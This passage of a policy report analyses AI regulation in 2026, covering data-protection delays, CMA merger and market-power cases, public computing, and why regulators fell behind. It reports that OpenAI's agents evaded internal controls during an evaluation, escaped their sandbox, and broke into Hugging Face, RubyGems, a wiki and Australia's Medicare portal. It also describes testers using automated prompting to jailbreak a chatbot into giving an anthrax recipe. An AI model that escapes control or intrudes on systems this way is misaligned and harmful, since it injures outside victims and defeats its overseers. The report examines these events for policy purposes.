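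The main regulatory cause of delay was data-protection law, especially as applied to training on personal data. Images, audio and live video caused more difficulty than text. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. Figueiredo (2026) reported the same in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. However, the act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and enforcement began after the data ended. The study therefore cannot show whether enforcement will cause delays.

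Smith uses the 7% figure to argue against the new AI clause in Britain's cyber bill. The figure does show that regulation can reduce people's access, but the regulation was general law, the kind supporters of this position want to rely on. Britain and the EU had similar data-protection laws over the period, and GovAI thinks the EU fared worse because its regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and were slower to explain how they applied to language models. Existing law can therefore also delay a release if companies do not know what it requires.

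Release delays had also eased. No publicly released model arrived late in either market in the first five months of 2026, although companies limited some specialised models to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national-security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Officials suspended Fable 5 under an existing export-control law, which fits that view. The model went on sale on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday, according to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026).

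Open-weight models complicate the case for relying on existing law and voluntary cooperation. Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, warns that new federal rules could crush these models and protect the dominant companies. But voluntary early access works best for a company like Anthropic, which can give a new model to a few partners first and switch it off if something goes wrong. Developers of open-weight models can't switch them off after release. Punishing harm afterwards is also harder, because several people may have modified the model by then, as speakers noted at a discussion reported in Keith's *Panel* (2026).

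### Dangerous conduct before release

The Hugging Face attack is a good test of the claim that general law is enough, because it began in an internal evaluation at OpenAI. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says the agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released.

At first the agents were only evading controls on OpenAI's own systems. They had not injured anyone outside the company, so nobody could sue. Medical and financial regulators had no reason to be involved, since no hospital or bank was using the unreleased model. Under general law, officials had no way to find out what was happening.

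That changed when the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* explains that a person who did the same would probably have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. But the act requires intent, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that no human at OpenAI intended the attack. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats OpenAI's liability under the act as an open question.

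Civil claims look more promising. To win a negligence case, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, was careless, and caused it a recognised injury. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also allows civil claims for some kinds of damage. A Californian law, AB 316, stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that their AI acted autonomously, according to Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*. A company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

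Reporting duties applied mainly to the victim. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) explains that an organisation in Britain or the EU must treat a breach of personal data the same way whether or not a human caused it. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, adds that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the incident. State frontier AI laws require reports only for much worse events, such as those with more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, and for some kinds of dangerous deception.

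Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, still thinks existing law is probably adequate. He wants meaningful penalties for AI cyberattacks, but told a Politico event, "I'm not even sure that we need to reinvent the wheel". He thinks the legal system already handles cyberattacks well, and that officials mainly need to enforce the law and adapt it to AI. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, worries instead that self-serving hype about the attack will steer regulators towards the wrong fixes.

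Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, said at the discussion Keith reported that courts could concentrate on the developer's conduct: "The lawyers aren’t coming for the model; they’re coming for your company." In such a case, the court would examine how well the company had isolated its tests and monitored its agents. The prospect of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to take care before anything escapes. Negligence should also be easier to prove next time, because no large developer can now plausibly claim that an escape was unforeseeable.

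This reply is persuasive when a victim knows who attacked it and wants compensation. But Hugging Face chose not to sue, so the attack will not produce a judgment on what precautions a developer owes to others. Many victims may never learn enough to bring a claim. OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, and the company did not disclose this until outside researchers found out. Neal Swaelens, who runs a security company and so has a commercial interest in better monitoring, told Infosecurity Magazine that an OpenAI agent's activity in Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose.

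General law also gives officials little warning when a model behaves dangerously but the developer contains it. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues for safeguards on risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as on public releases. Supporters of existing law can answer that no one has been harmed at that point and that the company has the best information about its own tests. But this leaves the company to decide whether to warn others, when a warning would embarrass it.

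Arnold and Llerena propose a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines plane crashes and can demand evidence. The investigator would open an inquiry only when a clear trigger applied, limit the inquiry to the incident, and protect confidential information. Companies would not need its approval for their models, so it would avoid many of the burdens that opponents of licensing fear. But Congress would have to create it, and unless the triggers included near misses, it would not learn about a dangerous model that had stayed inside the company that built it.

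## The case for competition law and public computing

A safety law can make a developer test its models, report incidents and hire an auditor, but the same few companies still own the chips, data centres and data. Some critics see that ownership as the underlying problem. The owners decide who can build an AI model and at what price, and people who want to check or challenge their work may have to rent equipment from them. These critics want competition authorities to limit the companies' control and governments to own some computing power.

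The AI Now Institute makes a broad version of this argument. Its 2023 report *Confronting Tech Power* describes three advantages of the largest technology companies: they hold data that others cannot get, they own the computing power, and governments treat them as national assets in a contest with China. That status gives ministers a reason to regulate them less strictly. Ownership of computing power also affects oversight, because a university that wanted to repeat a developer's safety tests on a large scale would probably rent from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which sell AI models or have invested in a company that does.

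### Why the market might tend towards monopoly

The economic reasoning comes from *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), which argues that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve every customer more cheaply than two. If two developers each spend $500 million training equally good models, society pays twice for the same ability. Because people can use a model for so many tasks, the winner might in the extreme case "compete for the entire economy".

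Vipra and Korinek argued that competition authorities should keep the market open to challengers, and in particular stop a leading developer from extending its power into the products that others build on models. They also argued that other regulators should set standards for safety, reliability and compatibility, since customers cannot punish a monopolist by leaving. They expected strong competition among models behind the frontier and saw less need for competition authorities to step in there.

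Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre sceptical of tougher competition rules, dispute the claim that data gives its owners an unbeatable lead in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (2024). They point out that OpenAI launched the first hugely popular chatbot in 2022, when Google and Meta had far more data.

Competition among models since then supports Manne and Auer. But OpenAI and Anthropic caught up with Google with help from cloud companies. xAI did so without a large cloud company as its main backer, but its founder was the richest man in the world. The case for intervention is therefore stronger for computing power than for models.

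### The test for reviewing a merger in Britain

Competition authorities can try to stop companies from gaining power through mergers. In Britain the CMA can block a merger or make the companies undo it, but only if the deal meets conditions in the Enterprise Act 2002:

- Two businesses have "ceased to be distinct", because they have come under common ownership or control.
- The deal is large enough. In 2024 this meant that the target had UK turnover above £70 million, or that the two businesses together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK.
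- If the companies have already completed the deal, no more than four months have passed since completion, or since the important facts came out if that was later.

The CMA can review a deal that gives one company control over another, even without a majority of the shares. The lowest level of control, called material influence, lets a company sway another's commercial policy. De facto control lets it determine that policy. The CMA can also review a deal that moves a company from material influence to de facto control. It has said that a contract to supply computing can create material influence if the developer comes to depend on the supplier. British companies do not normally have to notify the CMA of a merger, so it also has to look for deals itself.

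### Four AI deals

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. The CMA saw no reason to investigate, because OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain. In February 2023, Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note as it was investing another $10 billion. The CMA again did not investigate, because it thought Microsoft had probably held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and the new agreements had not changed that.

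The CMA opened an investigation in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and OpenAI reinstated him within days. By then the CMA was too late to review the influence Microsoft had gained in 2019, so it had to determine whether that influence had since grown into de facto control.

The evidence was mixed. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) records that Microsoft could not appoint a director, but that it had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing and held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. It later told the CMA about Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. The CMA removed the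 names of the inputs from the published text.

In January 2025 Microsoft gave up some of its exclusivity, which let OpenAI obtain computing elsewhere. Six weeks later the CMA concluded that it had no power to review the partnership, because Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. The CMA added that this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, pointed out that the CMA had taken 15 months to settle whether it had jurisdiction.

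The CMA went further with Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including two of its founders, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology, but did not buy the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* nevertheless treats the deal as a merger, on the grounds that a team and its know-how can count as a business, since AI technology quickly goes out of date without the people who develop it.

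The CMA counted ChatGPT as a Microsoft product when it calculated Microsoft's share of the chatbot market, because Microsoft had held influence over OpenAI since 2019. Microsoft and Inflection's combined share was more than 25%, of which Inflection added at most 5 percentage points. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and had failed to gain more, and its rivals did not see it as a serious threat.

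Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic, became its main cloud provider and gained the right to advise its managers on significant business issues. But Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) reports that officials tried various market definitions without finding one that gave the two companies a combined 25% share. The CMA therefore never had to decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic.

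Google also held non-voting shares in Anthropic, lent it money, supplied it with computing and had the right to be consulted on important matters. After reading many internal documents, the CMA found no material influence. Some of Google's rights were in a private side letter the companies first signed in October 2022. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* states that the regulator learned of these rights only in April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon.

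| Deal | Decision | Did Microsoft, Amazon or Google gain enough control? | Was the deal large enough? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Yes | Yes, by market share | Reviewed and cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Undecided | No | No power to review |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Turnover too low; share undecided | No power to review |
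| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Influence in 2019, but no later rise to control | Undecided | No power to review |

Only the smallest of these deals got a full assessment of its effect on competition. The legal test was based on a developer's sales, but a young developer can be worth billions before it sells much in Britain, and the four months may have run out by the time it does.

Parliament has since dealt with part of this. Since January 2025 the CMA can also review a deal if one company has at least 33% of a British market and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has some link to the UK, whatever its sales. Amazon has 30% to 40% of the British cloud market, so the CMA might now be able to decide whether Amazon influences Anthropic. The change would not have helped with OpenAI, because the obstacle there was timing.

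### Strategic market status

Merger law deals with changes in ownership, so it does not address power that a company already has. Parliament passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 to deal with that power. The CMA can give a company strategic market status in a particular digital activity if it has substantial and entrenched market power there and a position of strategic significance. Designation lasts five years and does not imply that the company has broken the law. The CMA can then impose rules of conduct, such as a duty to treat rivals fairly, and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

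Google became the first company to receive strategic market status on 10 October 2025, for general search. The designation covers the AI summaries above search results but not Google's Gemini chatbot. Publishers complain that the summaries use their articles and reduce visits to their sites, and they fear losing their place in search results if they refuse. The CMA has since proposed measures to ensure publishers are treated fairly, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* (2026). These measures would regulate Google's use of AI because of its position in search.

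The CMA has been more hesitant about cloud computing. In July 2025 the independent group that ran its cloud inquiry found that Amazon and Microsoft had entrenched market power, and that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google more for some business software than customers paid for it on Microsoft's own cloud. The group could have proposed remedies itself, but instead recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies strategic market status.

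On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to open those investigations. It accepted voluntary commitments from Amazon and Microsoft to reduce egress fees and make their services work better with other clouds, and planned to review progress after six months. Kirkwood (2026), in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, notes that this departed from the recommendation of the CMA's own investigators. Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026) raises the question of whether the CMA is making too little use of its new powers.

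There are arguments for the board's choice. The law firm Steptoe, in *UK Competition And Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments* (2026), argues that Parliament wanted a flexible system that allows negotiated solutions, and that the CMA is short-staffed, having lost 20% to 30% of its staff in some areas of competition enforcement. A promise to cut egress fees can also help customers sooner than an investigation. But Amazon and Microsoft can go back on their commitments, as developers can with voluntary safety tests, and the CMA would have to open a new investigation before it could bind them.

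The CMA's board opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, which includes Windows, Office and the Copilot assistant. On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the CMA cited barriers to switching and was examining how Microsoft bundles its products and treats Copilot's rivals. If a company's staff do all their work in Office, Microsoft can put Copilot in front of them with no extra effort, while a competing assistant may not be able to read their files easily. The CMA hopes to keep the market for AI assistants open while it is still new.

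The CMA is due to make a final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Ofcom, the communications regulator, began looking into the cloud market in 2022, so more than four years will have passed before Microsoft's licensing falls under the new regime. The CMA will still have to write the rules of conduct after that.

### Cases in the American courts

American law allows a company to have a monopoly but forbids it from gaining or keeping one by shutting out rivals. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had done this in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make Google the default. AI was a major consideration in the remedies he announced in September 2025.

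Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, browser or Gemini app. A phone maker can therefore take Google's money for installing Gemini and still install ChatGPT. He also ordered Google to share some of its search index and data on users' searches with qualified competitors, which could help an AI company whose chatbot needs current information from the web. But he refused to make Google sell Chrome or stop paying for default placement. One of his reasons was that AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been for decades.

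The Justice Department had originally wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies too. Anthropic objected that this would harm its ability to compete, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025. A remedy against a large company can harm a start-up that depends on its money more than the dependence itself does. Google appealed against the ruling in January 2026.

The FTC's case against Meta showed how slow litigation can hurt the government. The agency sued in December 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that it had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly, largely because TikTok and YouTube had become strong competitors. The market for AI models would probably change even more during a case of that length.

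Private companies can also sue. In August 2025 xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, claiming that their deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone unfairly excluded other chatbots. Later that year a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss the case, which meant only that the claims were plausible enough to continue.

American merger law has a gap like the one in the Inflection case. Companies must notify the authorities before large purchases of shares or assets, but a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers may not count as a purchase. In December 2025, for a reported price of about $20 billion, Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a rival chip designer, and hired its founder and other senior staff.

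### Separating cloud from models

AI Now wants to go further than rules of conduct. Its 2023 paper *Computational Power and AI*, by Jai Vipra with Sarah Myers West, proposes separating the layers of the industry so that a company with power over computing cannot use it to gain power over AI models. In practice, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to choose between renting out computing and owning frontier models, and they would probably have to sell their stakes in other developers.

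In 1906, Congress barred railways from carrying most goods that they produced themselves, because some railways owned coal mines and could overcharge rival mines for transport. A cloud company that trains AI models has the same conflict of interest. When chips are scarce, it must turn some customers away, and it can favour its own developers or start-ups in which it holds shares.

A milder rule would leave the companies intact but require them to offer competitors the same prices and access as their own developers. This would be hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to judge whether a refusal came from a real shortage or from favouritism. Separation would remove the reason for favouritism.

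Opponents of separation reply that scale and integration make AI cheaper. Google designs its chips, data centres and models together, so its engineers can adjust each to suit the others. A separate chip company would know less about the data centres and models, and both companies would need to make a profit. Separation could also cut off funding for newcomers, since cloud companies paid for much of the early growth of OpenAI and Anthropic.

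A developer can get many of the benefits of close cooperation with a cloud company without common ownership, which weakens the argument about efficiency. Anthropic, for example, trains models on chips from both Amazon and Google under contract, although neither company owns it outright. The argument about money is harder to answer. If a government broke the link between cloud companies and start-ups, it would have to rely on other investors to replace the funding, and frontier models now cost more than most investors can afford.

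Separation would also not reduce concentration within the cloud market. If Microsoft sold its AI business, its share of the British cloud market would be unchanged. Reducing that share would require breaking up the cloud business itself or helping its competitors grow.

Governments have legal ways to force separation. An American court can order it after finding an illegal monopoly, though judges can be reluctant to do so, as Mehta's decision shows. The British authorities can order a company to sell assets after a market investigation, without proving that it broke the law. In 2009 they ordered the airport operator BAA to sell Gatwick and Stansted. The CMA had the same kind of power in its cloud inquiry and did not use it.

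### Supervising critical suppliers

Regulators can also accept that a few companies will remain dominant and supervise them directly. Britain has started to do this in finance. Many banks rent computing from the same suppliers, so one failure could stop thousands of payments at once. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate such a supplier as a "critical third party". The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee the supplier together.

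The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). Three of those four subsidiaries are Irish or Luxembourg companies, so the regime also reaches suppliers based abroad. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (The Paypers, *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*), but none of the nine is a specialist AI developer.

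Designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents to the regulators, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). The regulators can also gather information, and make and enforce rules for these suppliers, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. These duties and powers come close to the five powers that no British regulator has over frontier models.

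But the powers cover only the resilience of services supplied to the financial sector. The regulators can ask Microsoft how quickly it would restore a bank's systems after a failure, but they cannot use the regime to make Microsoft cut its prices or to check whether a model would help someone attack a power station. The Treasury could designate more suppliers, and the Commons Treasury Committee has said that specific AI companies may need designation as banks use AI more, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

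If the Treasury had designated Anthropic before the American government forced it to switch off Fable 5 in June, British regulators could have required the company to plan for a sudden loss of service and to keep the banks informed, though they could not have restored the model. Such supervision helps customers cope with depending on a few suppliers, but does not end that dependence.

### Public computing

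Governments can also buy computers and let researchers use them. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) offers researchers and students free access to computing, data and models. In January 2023 a federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years to build it. Alphabet spent more than that on buildings and equipment every five days in the third quarter of 2026.

The National Science Foundation started a public computing pilot in January 2024, using government computers and contributions from companies including Nvidia and Microsoft. Its initial capacity was 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, roughly that of 3,800 Nvidia H100 chips. In 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a longer-term operations centre, offering up to $35 million over five years.

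Britain's equivalent is the AI Research Resource. Its largest machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. California's SB 53 set up a group to design a public cluster called CalCompute, with a report due by 1 January 2027, but provided no money to build it.

The table compares these projects with Colossus, the cluster in Tennessee where xAI trained Grok-3. Epoch AI estimated the cost of its hardware at about $7 billion in early 2025, and xAI has built much more since then.

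| Project | Budget | Chips | Share of Colossus in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, 2024 | $2.6 billion requested for the full programme | Equivalent to about 3,800 H100s | 2% |
| Isambard-AI, 2025 | £225 million | 5,448 | 3% |
| CalCompute | None in SB 53 | None | 0% |
| Colossus, early 2025 | About $7 billion | About 200,000 | 100% |

Critics conclude that public clusters are too small to matter. Isambard-AI's chips can each perform about 10^15 operations a second. If they achieved 35% of that speed, like the example cluster at the start, the whole machine would manage:

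5,448 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.9 × 10^18 operations a second

It would take about 20 months to reach 10^26 operations, even with no other users. By then the result would be far behind the frontier.

The same calculation is more favourable for older or more efficient models. Isambard-AI could match the training compute of GPT-4 in about four months, and that of the base model for DeepSeek's R1 in about 20 days. These figures exclude the experiments needed before a successful run, and Britain would also need skilled people to do the work. Still, a public cluster of this size could train a useful model for science or a minority language, and researchers could use it to study open-weight models without asking a developer's permission. AISI has priority access to the British machines, so it can run some of its own experiments there.

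Supporters disagree about whether public computing should produce a public competitor to OpenAI or let universities and regulators check what companies claim. Present budgets are far too low to build a competitor, but a few thousand chips would allow much of the checking, provided that the companies give access to their models or release the weights.

The British government plans to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. If it bought chips like those in Isambard-AI, that would mean about 109,000 of them, roughly half as many as Colossus had in early 2025.

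Public spending can also strengthen the companies it is meant to counterbalance. In 2021 AI Now and the research group Data & Society warned that the planned American resource would probably rent capacity from the big cloud companies, giving them public money and a new generation of researchers trained on their systems. Public ownership avoids the rent, but the publicly owned Isambard-AI still runs on Nvidia chips. A government could spread its orders among several chipmakers, as Britain did when it chose Intel chips for Dawn, the smaller machine in Cambridge, but researchers then have to adapt their software.

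Governments also change their minds about funding public computing. In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource. Five months later it announced a twentyfold expansion of the Resource.

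## Why regulators fell behind

The lag has five common explanations: AI develops faster than lawmakers work, officials know less than developers, public bodies have too little money, they have too few legal powers, and politicians chose to wait. These overlap, since a legislature that wanted to regulate could provide both money and powers. Comparing governments helps to separate them. If speed were the only cause, every government would be about equally late, while those that decided to regulate would have kept up if the delay were purely a political choice.

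### How long laws take

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. The table applies the slower rate to three laws.

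| Law | Proposed | In force | Time taken | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | About 4 times |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | About 11 times |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months | About 250 times |

AISI and Anthropic have since estimated the recent doubling time at about four months, which would raise the figures for California and New York to 8 and 45. METR's tasks are mostly in software and have clear right answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. New models come out at even shorter intervals. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

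The European Commission proposed its AI Act 19 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the original text had no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators had to add them during the legislative process.

Speed is a weaker explanation for why the American and British governments fell behind. Biden's reporting duty took effect within three months of his order, and the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Officials can move quickly when they already have, or think they have, the legal power to act. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, judged the federal government "largely unprepared" for the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, despite more than a year of signs that such models were coming. CISA, which helps defend critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

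### Why fixed definitions age

A rule based on a numerical threshold can go out of date even if a legislature passes it quickly. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers to practice problems, than from a larger first stage of training. Both models probably fall below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, although GPT-5 was much more capable than GPT-4.5.

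Better methods also reduce the compute needed for any given ability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the requirement had halved about every eight months. If that continues, then after t months:

compute needed = original compute × 2^(−t/8)

Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. By December 2026, 38 months later, a developer could match the performance of a 2023 model trained at that threshold with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-seventh as many. The estimate is loose because the study's range for the halving time of the operations needed, 5 to 14 months, gives anything from 5 × 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^25.

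A training threshold also misses capability gains from running the finished model differently, such as giving it longer to reason or having hundreds of copies work together, as OpenAI had done before the Hugging Face attack.

The threshold still covers many of the largest models, and Epoch expected OpenAI's next generation to use more training compute again. The threshold is more likely to miss companies that reach the same ability a year or two later with less compute.

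Definitions of incidents also become outdated. Less than ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI's agents broke into another company in a way that the law's reporting requirement probably did not cover.

### What an outsider can learn about a model

A developer knows what data went into a model, which tests it failed and how it behaved inside the company, while an official sees mainly what the developer chooses to show. Economists call this gap information asymmetry, and its size depends on the kind of access an evaluator has.

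| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public version | What users and persistent attackers can get from the model | Abilities behind the safeguards; unreleased models |
| A version without safeguards | What a thief, or someone who defeats the safeguards, could do with it | How well the safeguards work; why the model acts as it does |
| Weights and internal signals | Some reasoning that the answers do not reveal; abilities that further training brings out | Much of the model's workings, since methods for reading them are unreliable |
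| Training records and logs | Whether the model practised on the test questions; how it behaved in internal use | Anything the company did not record |

An evaluator needs the model both with and without safeguards, because a refusal to explain how to make a weapon may mean that the model cannot do so, or only that it has learned to decline. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes AISI testers asking a chatbot for help making anthrax. The chatbot declined, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. They needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

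An unsuccessful attack is harder to interpret. If testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 failures, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, so a million similar attempts by users could produce 1,000 dangerous answers. Real attackers may also think of methods the testers did not try. Testers who know how the safeguards work can look for weak points directly, which is one reason a developer's cooperation helps.

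AISI has shown that public officials can overcome much of this disadvantage. It found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and it published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. But it could test only the models it could obtain, and better scientists would not have given it access to more. In 2024 a Commons committee reported that some developers had not given the institute access before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*).

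### Money, staff and pay

AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, or $88 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. CAISI, now called CAISSI, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISSI's funding at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, so some reports give AISI about eight times as much money and others about six. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI.

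AISI and CAISI are both tiny beside a frontier developer. OpenAI employs several thousand people and has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, or $137 million a day. AISI's annual budget would cover about 15 hours of that spending, and CAISI's $15 million would cover less than three. The comparison exaggerates the disadvantage, since testing a model costs far less than building one and the developer can lend its own computers for the tests.

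Britain is adding to its lead. The October 2026 Budget gave AISI an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly twice AISI's present annual budget. Professional Security Magazine's *Budget comments* lists another £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control.

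In the United States, H.R. 9363 would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million but withdrew an amendment for that amount, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer reports that a House rule prevented the bill from exceeding $20 million.

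Pay may be a harder problem than the total budget. Most offers from the AI Security Institute (AISI) are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*. Nearly half of the top salary is a technical allowance on top of a £74,605 base. Pave (2026), a company that sells pay data, found that senior AI research scientists typically receive more than $4 million in shares when they join a company. If they earn the shares over four years, as is common, that is about $1 million a year in addition to salary, compared with roughly $193,000 for AISI's best-paid specialists. Pave's data covers many kinds of company, and shares in a start-up may turn out to be worth much less.

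Some experts accept the lower pay. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that extracted the anthrax recipe, studied at Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend.

Resources help explain the difference between the two institutes. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. But despite having far more money, AISI had no more power than CAISI to delay those models.

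### The missing powers

Regulators in Britain and the United States still cannot require developers to submit models for testing before release. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single British statutory oversight body with power to impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. In the United States, neither the federal government nor the companies are legally required to act on CAISI's findings. CAISI staff seem to have tested Anthropic's models days before the Fable suspension, but Transformer concludes that their results had little influence on the decision.

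Access that depends on consent can also be interrupted, as British testing was in September. Anthropic had told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had its Mythos 5.1 model, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

The European Commission has the legal powers that Britain and the United States lack, but it still learned of some agent incidents from the press. Officials can make little use of a legal power until they know when to use it, so Europe's experience also supports the explanations based on knowledge and speed.

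### The case that governments chose to wait

The revoked American order is the strongest evidence that regulation fell behind by choice. Companies were already reporting large training runs when Trump cancelled the requirement, so neither the speed of AI development nor government ignorance can explain why it ended. The cost of compliance can't explain much either, since the requirement affected so few companies.

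In Britain, Labour had a large enough majority to pass its promised AI bill but postponed it. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes that the previous Conservative government had also chosen not to legislate, for the sake of flexibility, agility and innovation.

The Trump administration has also weakened CAISI, the expert body it inherited. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that he was removed partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Its officials have since been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

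Critics fear the White House could now alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. A White House official defended a plan to move three of the centre's senior staff by citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

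Congress's inaction was less of a deliberate choice. Many members of both parties want rules for frontier developers, but their bills have stalled because they have not agreed on what should happen to state laws.

Waiting for better evidence was reasonable in 2023, but it was no reason to stop collecting reports, which would have provided some of that evidence with little burden.

Political choice is therefore the best explanation for why neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a national statute for frontier models. It cannot explain why the EU and New York, which chose to legislate, took so long to bring their duties into force. Speed and lack of knowledge better explain those delays.

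### Updating rules without a new statute

A legislature can put lasting duties in a statute and let a regulator change the technical details. The EU AI Act lets the Commission change its compute threshold and designate a model below it as a systemic risk. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend new definitions each year, but the legislature has to pass them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks regulation must become more flexible to keep up with the technology.

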